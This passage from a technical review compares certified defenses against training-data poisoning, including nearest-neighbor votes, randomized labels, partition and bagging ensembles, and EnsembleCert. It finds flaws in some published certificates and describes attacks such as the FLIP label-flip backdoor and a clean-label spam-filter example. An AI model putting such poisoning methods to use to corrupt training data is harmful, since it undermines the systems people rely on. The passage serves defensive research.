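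A defender can avoid the problem by fixing k before looking at the data, since the theorem is sound for any k chosen this way. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 by default for both of their datasets. The criticism applies to a filter that tunes k on data an attacker may have touched and then computes the certificate as if k had been given. A rule such as "one tenth of the training examples" does not quite fix k, because an attacker can change k by inserting examples. The distance in rNN must also be fixed in advance.

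Fixing k in advance gives up any accuracy that tuning might add. A compromise is to tune k over a short list, such as 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and compute the theorem's radius for each value. If the same class wins for all three, the smallest radius holds whichever value cross-validation picks.

### A ridge penalty computed from the labels

The linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues has the same weakness in a less visible place. Its certificate treats the weight of each training label as fixed. The weights depend on the ridge penalty λ, which in all their experiments came from the formula

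λ = (1+q) · σ̂² · κ · k/(2n).

Here k is the number of features, n is the number of training examples, and κ is the condition number of XᵀX, which measures how close some features come to duplicating others. An attacker who only flips labels cannot change these, but every flip changes σ̂², which estimates how badly the features fit the labels. σ̂² is the sum of squared errors of a regression without the penalty, divided by n − k.

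If σ̂² is 0.02 for the 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens with 50 features, the sum of squared errors is about 259. Flipping a label that the regression fits well adds about 1 to this sum, so 100 such flips raise it to about 359 and increase λ by 39%. A larger penalty shrinks the weights, which tends to lower the scores and push predictions from class 1 toward class 0.

The smoothing proof compares the votes of one training function under two distributions of noisy labels. It doesn't cover a defender that computes λ once from the labels it receives, because an attack then changes the training function as well as the distribution. The general theorem would apply if every imagined training run computed λ from its own noisy labels. But the weights would then vary from run to run, and the Chernoff formula, which multiplies one factor per label, would no longer be valid.

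The effect on most certificates may be small, since a moderate change in λ matters only for scores close to the threshold, but the published radii are not strictly proved for the procedure that produced them. No later paper appears to have raised the issue. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses this smoothed linear classifier as one of its base models and doesn't mention how it sets the penalty.

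A simple repair is to choose λ in advance, or to keep the formula and replace σ̂² with ¼, the largest variance a label of 0 or 1 can have. A defender can also bound the attacker's influence on λ. Flipping r labels changes the length of the vector of n regression errors by at most √r. In the example the length is 16.1, so after 100 flips it lies between 6.1 and 26.1, and λ lies between 0.14 and 2.6 times its original value. A certificate that held for every λ in this range would be sound.

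ScaLabelCert avoids the problem because its kernel regression experiments use preset penalties, from 0.01 to 100 on CIFAR-10, and the limit on the constant C in its SVM version depends only on the training inputs. Meyer and colleagues include the choice of such settings in their definition of a learning algorithm, but their exact method for linear models also treats the penalty as a constant.

### Poisoned inputs with correct labels

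Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their defense is also the first certified defense against clean-label attacks. They argue that altering an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label to create the same mismatch.

The classifier's weights depend on the training inputs. Flipping a label changes one term of the weighted sum, but altering one input changes the matrix X of training inputs, and with it the weight of every training example.

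A small spam filter shows how much this can matter. Its only feature is the number of suspicious phrases. Ten training emails are spam and contain three such phrases each, ten are legitimate and contain none, and λ is fixed at 1. A new email with four phrases gets the score

4 × (10 × 3)/(10 × 3² + 1) = 120/91 ≈ 1.32,

so the filter returns "spam". Each flipped spam label lowers the score by 0.13, and it takes seven flips to bring it below ½. The exact radius is six flips. Randomized smoothing with q = 0.1 and the Chernoff bound certifies one.

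Now the attacker rewrites one of the ten spam emails so that it contains 100 suspicious phrases. It is still spam, and its label is still correct. The score of the new email becomes

4 × (9 × 3 + 100)/(9 × 3² + 100² + 1) = 508/10,082 ≈ 0.05,

and the filter returns "legitimate". The extreme email dominates the regression, which now assigns about 0.013 to each phrase, because 100 phrases should add up to roughly 1.

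Limiting the size of the features would prevent such an extreme case. But the proof still applies only to datasets with the original inputs, so a radius for label flips gives no guarantee once an input changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues made the claim in passing, without a theorem. In their conclusion, they propose adding noise to the inputs to protect against more general poisoning. Weber and colleagues later did this with RAB, which covers small changes to the inputs.

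If the extractor is fixed, the kNN theorem covers clean-label attacks, because a rewritten example counts as one change whatever its label. The certificate may be loose against them, since an attacker who cannot assign false labels has to find inputs that look like the test email but really belong to another class.

For other learners, certifying robustness to slightly altered inputs is an open problem. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* shows how an ensemble could combine such certificates from its individual models, but notes that nobody has an efficient way to compute them at scale.

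### How realistic attacks on labels alone are

In some training pipelines, outsiders control only the labels. Dey and Islam give the examples of crowd workers who annotate images that somebody else collected and a shared "teacher" model whose outputs serve as labels for training another model.

FLIP is a backdoor attack that changes only the labels of the training data. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor, in which some images carry a trigger and a false label, and records how the models' parameters change during training. The attacker then searches for labels that make the parameters of a model trained on the clean images change in the same way, and flips the labels where this search most strongly favors a wrong class. The victim trains on the unaltered images with the flipped labels.

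On CIFAR-10, flipping 1,500 of the 50,000 labels made a standard network classify 99.7% of truck images as deer when a faint wave pattern, the trigger, was added across the whole image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points. When the attack aimed to have dogs classified as cats, it succeeded on 94.7% of triggered images. With a small patch in one corner as the trigger instead, the attack succeeded on only 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original work, which used patches in all four corners.

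This 3% budget is larger than the best label-flip certificates can handle on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracy of Rosenfeld and colleagues' method falls to that of a constant classifier at 427 flips, and ScaLabelCert reaches about 1,000. A nearest-neighbor vote with k = 5,000 can in principle withstand 1,500 changes, but only if the winning class leads by about 3,000 votes.

FLIP would not necessarily defeat these classifiers. A pointwise certificate allows for a separate attack on each test image, while FLIP uses one set of flips for a whole class. The dog-to-cat attack flipped the labels of 1,416 dog images, 28% of the 5,000 in the training set. In a vote among similar images, using features that were never trained to respond to the trigger, most labels would probably still be correct.

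When few labels are available, a much smaller attack is enough to do serious damage. According to *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, earlier work found that a single well-chosen label flip could cut a graph network's accuracy by over 17% on a small version of the Cora-ML citation network.

Other researchers consider control over labels the less realistic assumption. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) argues that attackers often cannot change labels, because human annotators or trusted pipelines supply them, so it studies poisoned images that annotators label correctly. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes clean-label attacks that succeed with very little poisoned data and limited knowledge of the target class. A label certificate suits a company that collects its own images and pays strangers to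 annotate them. If a company instead downloads images from the internet and has its own staff label them, the main risk is poisoned images.

Defenders can also look for false labels before training. Dey and Islam compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class and deleted images that fitted another class much better than their own. Deleting 2,981 images cut the truck-to-deer attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%, but deleting 2,728 images still left the dog-and-cat attack with a 24.3% success rate. When the attacker knew about this test and chose flips to avoid it, the test found only 1.4% of them. A cruder check, which counts how many of an image's neighbors have a different label, found 58.5% of the same flips.

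A defender who cleans the data this way before computing a certificate has to treat the cleaning as part of training. One flipped label can make several neighboring images look suspicious, and deleting them may remove several voters. The kNN theorem applied to the cleaned data would count that flip as a single change.

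## Comparison with partition methods

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) and bagging train each of many models on a small part of the data and combine their predictions by vote. One poisoned example therefore reaches only a few of the models, whatever learning method they use. How these methods compare with nearest neighbors and randomized labels depends mostly on how many votes one poisoned example can change and how accurate the individual votes are.

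### How many votes one poisoned example can change

Levine and Feizi assign each training example to a group using a hash that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of groups. They train one model on each group and predict the class with the most votes. The groups don't overlap, so an inserted or deleted example affects only one model, and the certified radius follows from the vote gap by the same formula as for kNN. The proof requires each model to depend only on its own group, so training must be exactly repeatable. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting each group's examples and fixing the random seed.

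A rewritten example can move from one group to another, which affects the models trained on both. If both models switch from the winning class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by four votes. In kNN it shrinks by at most two, because each example casts only one vote.

This disadvantage disappears for label flips. SS-DPA, Levine and Feizi's version of DPA for that attack, splits the data without using the labels, so a flipped example stays in its group and affects only one model. Because the attacker cannot change the inputs, every model can also use all of them without their labels. Levine and Feizi train one feature extractor on the unlabeled images and then a small classifier for each group.

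Bagging trains each model on b examples drawn at random, with replacement, from all N training examples. A sample avoids r rewritten examples with probability (1 − r/N)^b. In the worst case, every model whose sample contains one of them switches from the winner to the runner-up. According to *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, the prediction therefore holds as long as

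2 · (1 − (1 − r/N)^b) < p_a − p_b,

where p_a and p_b are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up over all possible samples. The paper also gives formulas for attackers who only insert or only delete, and proves that nobody can certify more without assuming something about the learner. The defender has to estimate the shares from a limited number of models, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence.

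Suppose a spam filter has 2,100 training emails, and spam wins with 18 of every 21 votes under each of three methods: kNN with 21 neighbors, DPA with 21 groups of 100 emails, and bagging with samples of 100. Legitimate mail wins ties. The table shows how many changes each certificate covers.

| Attack | kNN | DPA or SS-DPA | Bagging, if the vote shares are known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite emails | 7 | 3 | 9 |
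| Flip labels | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Insert emails | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Delete emails | 7 | 7 | 26 |

Bagging handles rewritten emails better than DPA because a rewritten email appears in about 4.7% of the random samples but can affect two of DPA's 21 models, or 9.5%. The two methods are close for label flips. Levine and Feizi calculate that with 60,000 examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flips, an attacker can affect 16.7% of the models with fixed groups and 15.4% with random samples. Fixed groups need far fewer models because there is no vote share to estimate.

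Later methods combine the two ideas. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each example to train several models according to a fixed pattern. Chen and colleagues replace bagging's random draws with a hash, which limits how many models each poisoned example can reach.

DPA's proof requires only that an example's group not depend on the other examples. A spam filter could therefore assign reports to groups by the account that sent them. All reports from one account would then reach the same model, so an attacker with m accounts could corrupt at most m votes, however many reports each account sent. A unanimous vote of 201 such models would withstand an attacker with 100 accounts.

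### Nearest neighbors against bagging and DPA

Jia and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbor certificates with those of both methods, choosing parameters that gave similar accuracy on clean data. On MNIST they used rNN with a distance of 4, bagging with 1,000 models trained on 20 images each, and DPA with 2,500 groups averaging 24 images each. With 1,000 poisoned training examples, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's.

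The gap to DPA is a poor measure of how well DPA's models classify, because DPA cannot certify any prediction against more than 625 poisoned examples. Even a unanimous vote of its 2,500 models withstands at most 1,250 corrupted voters, and Jia and colleagues count two corrupted voters per poisoned example. DPA's certified accuracy at 1,000 poisoned examples must therefore be zero, whereas rNN certified 40.8% of the test images and bagging 17.9%.

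Joint certification, which counts how many predictions survive the same attack, added 15.1 points to rNN's result. If rNN were certified one prediction at a time, as bagging was, it would reach 25.7%, still 7.8 points ahead of bagging. Bagging had no joint certificate at the time, and Chen and colleagues later published the first one.

If the attacker can only insert examples, DPA with 2,500 groups could certify predictions against up to 1,250 insertions, more than the same models could certify if the attacker rewrote examples. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, DPA with 3,000 groups classified 93.4% of clean MNIST images correctly and certified half of the test images against 509 insertions or deletions. The same votes certify half of the images against only 254 rewritten examples.

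On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues matched accuracy by using 500 groups for DPA and samples of 300 images for bagging. With these settings, DPA can certify against at most 125 rewritten examples, and bagging with 1,000 models against about 109. A vote of 5,000 neighbors can certify against up to 2,500. The nearest-neighbor methods therefore do better at a few hundred poisoned examples, provided that the clean accuracy used for the comparison is acceptable.

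### SS-DPA against randomized labels

Levine and Feizi summarize each method by its median certified robustness, the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The table gives their results and the total training time for all groups on a single graphics processor. The times for SS-DPA exclude training the feature extractor.

| Dataset and method | Groups | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness | Training time |
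|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DPA | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 insertions or deletions | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST, DPA | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 insertions or deletions | 13.5 hours |
| MNIST, SS-DPA | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 flips | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 insertions or deletions | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 insertions or deletions | 2.4 hours |
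| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 flips | 0.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 flips | 5.5 hours |

The corresponding median for the smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues is 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and below 200 on MNIST. SS-DPA was also much more accurate on clean data. Part of the difference on MNIST comes from the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 components computed from the pixels, while Levine and Feizi used RotNet, a network that learns features by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Both used SimCLR on CIFAR-10, so the comparison there is more direct.

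Partitioning has a much larger advantage over randomized labels when the learner is an arbitrary neural network. As calculated earlier, 10,000 models trained on randomly flipped labels certify only two flips at q = 0.1, even if they all agree, while a unanimous vote of 1,000 SS-DPA models certifies at least 499. In SS-DPA, a flipped label can affect only one model. With randomized labels it can affect every model, so the certificate depends on ruling out rare outcomes, which takes many samples.

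To classify handwritten ones and sevens, Levine and Feizi sort the images into two clusters without using labels, then give each of 13,007 models a single labeled image. If the test image is in the same cluster as the model's labeled image, the model predicts that label, and otherwise it predicts the other one. The vote is 95.5% accurate, and every prediction withstands 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. A radius of 5,952 implies a vote of 12,456 to 551. In a kNN vote, only labels near the test image count, but here a seven in the other cluster is also evidence that the test image is a one. The clustering separates the images, and the labels only determine which cluster is called one and which is called seven.

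Partitioning does much worse when the attacker can change the inputs as well as the labels. Each model must then learn from its own group alone. On CIFAR-10, with the 50,000 training images split into groups of 1,000, the individual models are only 56% accurate, and half of the test images are certified against nine insertions.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Whether a different defense could do much better depends on how much poison any learner can tolerate on the task. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input accurately, then no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. They assume the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples. The intuition is that if one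 example in n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will usually contain some poison.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few simple tasks. In one, the possible inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorize them. With 1,000 possible inputs, the learner needs about 700 random examples for an even chance of seeing a particular one. In a training set of 60,000, that input appears about 60 times, and an attacker can remove all information about its label by deleting those copies. Doubling the number of possible inputs doubles the number of examples the learner needs and halves the number of deletions the attacker needs.

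In another of their tasks, the features separate K classes perfectly, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to which class. This takes a number of examples proportional to K, and the attacker succeeds by swapping the labels of two classes, which changes about 2N/K examples. They also prove the conjecture for classes whose inputs follow isotropic Gaussian distributions.

Partitioning comes within a constant factor of this limit. A defender with N training examples who gives each model n of them can train N/n models. If the right class leads the runner-up by a share τ of the votes, the certificate covers about τN/(2n) changes. With 60,000 examples, 50 per model and a lead of 60% of the votes, it covers about 360 changes. If the conjecture holds, any further large gains would have to come from learners that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's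 models with stronger data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. At similar certified accuracy, the number of tolerated changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs.

The conjecture concerns an attacker who targets one input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy, because one poisoned dataset may be unable to affect many test inputs at once. The factor the conjecture leaves open also matters in practice, since a defense that tolerates 100 changes and one that tolerates 400 can both be optimal up to this factor.

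The nearest-neighbor results looked like a counterexample, since kNN and rNN certified robustness to many more poisoned CIFAR-10 examples than DPA did when low clean accuracy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues concluded that nearest neighbors must be a more data-efficient learner at that level of accuracy. They made rNN, on the same HOG features, the base learner for DPA, and let each base model abstain if its group contained no example close enough to the test image. DPA's certified accuracy was then similar to that of kNN and rNN.

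The case where every group contains a single training example helps explain this result. Each model then votes for its example's label if the example is close enough to the test input and abstains otherwise, which is exactly the rNN vote. Rewriting an example affects two models, but one can only withdraw its vote and the other can only add one, so the lead shrinks by at most two, as in the kNN theorem. Jia and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to the number of voters that one poisoned example corrupts and to joint certification. The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the choice of learner and features accounts for much of that advantage.

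### Whether partitioning helps

The formula for DPA and SS-DPA assumes that a single change in a group is enough to change that model's vote, which can be far too pessimistic. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA with 50 models has a median certified robustness of 25, the most that 50 votes can give. At least half of the test images reach this limit, so the formula cannot measure their actual robustness.

EnsembleCert, from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drops this assumption for label flips. For each model and each class, the defender computes how many flips in that model's group would make it vote for that class. ScaLabelCert computes these numbers for very wide networks. EnsembleCert then finds the combination of changed votes that overturns the majority with the fewest flips. Moving a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap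 by two, while moving it to a third class closes the gap by one but may take fewer flips. Choosing the best option for every model is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which can be solved here in time proportional to the square of the number of models.

Suppose 2,100 training emails are relevant to a new message, and a defender divides them into 21 groups of 100, each with 60 emails labeled "spam" and 40 labeled "legitimate". Each group's model votes for the majority label, with ties going to "legitimate", so all 21 models vote for "spam". SS-DPA assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote, so it certifies the prediction against ten flips. EnsembleCert takes into account that changing each vote requires ten flips. An attacker must change 11 votes, which takes 110 flips, so EnsembleCert certifies 109.

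Without any partitioning, a single vote of all 2,100 emails is 1,260 to 840 and withstands 209 flips. The ensemble is weaker because the attacker can ignore ten of the 21 groups, so the large majorities in those groups don't help. Partitioning therefore roughly halves the robustness of a learner that is already a vote when dissenting labels are spread evenly over many groups. This is consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which disregards constant factors.

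The experiments show the same pattern for learners that are already robust. On CIFAR-10, using kernel regression with a strong penalty (λ = 100), EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with 10 groups and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, the median was 356 flips with 12 groups and 82 with 1,200. For support vector machines with a small constant C, the number of groups made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the number of certified flips fell sharply at first as the number of groups increased.

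The trend reversed as the penalty weakened, somewhere between λ = 5 and λ = 1. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of groups. A model with a weak penalty can change its vote after one or two flips, so the pessimistic assumption is nearly true and more voters give more protection.

The 219 flips are fewer than SS-DPA's median of 392, which came from 1,000 linear classifiers on the same SimCLR features. Levine and Feizi also computed their median over all test images, whereas the EnsembleCert paper counts only correctly classified ones, which makes a high median easier to reach. The EnsembleCert result shows that more groups can hurt a particular learner, but not that ten groups are the best choice for CIFAR-10.

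Single models trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same kind of model. On handwritten ones and sevens, a single kernel regression still had close to 80% certified accuracy at the attack size where its best ensemble, which had ten groups, reached zero. The smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues also had higher certified accuracy when it trained on the whole dataset than when the defender divided the data among several copies. SS-DPA's lead over that classifier therefore seems to come from its learner and certificate, not from partitioning itself.

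These findings cover learners whose predictions are close to weighted votes of the training labels. For an ordinary neural network, nobody can compute useful certificates for a single model at this scale, so it is unknown whether the network would be more robust than its ensemble. EnsembleCert can use looser certificates for finite networks. On CIFAR-10 with a few groups, these certificates improved on SS-DPA's formula, but the base models in that test were linear layers on fixed features.

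### Choosing a method

If attackers can supply or rewrite whole examples but the defender has features they could not influence, kNN is a strong choice. It needs no training and its certificate takes almost no extra computation, which suits a spam filter whose data changes every day. However, large certified radii require many neighbors, and therefore very good features. A defender who only needs to know how much a single attack could reduce accuracy should consider rNN, since it also supports joint certification.

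DPA and bagging are better suited to tasks where the models have to learn their own features, because both accept any learner, including neural networks. DPA is the better choice against inserted or deleted data, since its certificates hold with certainty and it needs only a few dozen to a few thousand small models. Bagging covers rewritten examples more efficiently but needs a large number of models to estimate its vote shares. Both methods need models that are reasonably accurate after training on a small share of the data, and DPA's results on CIFAR-10 show how much training on so little data can reduce accuracy.

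All four methods can also guard against backdoors, provided that adding the trigger to a test input is not enough to fool a model trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this assumption for ensembles.

If only labels can be poisoned and good features are available, a single ridge or kernel classifier with a preset penalty is usually the best starting point. The greedy count gives its exact radius with little computation, and in the experiments above it beat partitioned versions of itself. As shown earlier, randomized labels add little for such a classifier. If nobody can compute the robustness of the learner the defender wants to use, SS-DPA gives much larger radii with far less training than sampling models trained on noisy labels. EnsembleCert can improve on SS-DPA's radii if certificates for the individual models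 exist, but on CIFAR-10 it took about five seconds per prediction with 50 groups and almost two minutes with 500.

Partitioning leaves each model too little data when labels are scarce. With 20 labeled nodes in a citation network, ten groups would give each model two labels, and even a unanimous vote of ten could certify robustness to at most five label flips. With so few labels, LabelCert's exact integer program is practical to solve, and the defender can train one model on all 20.
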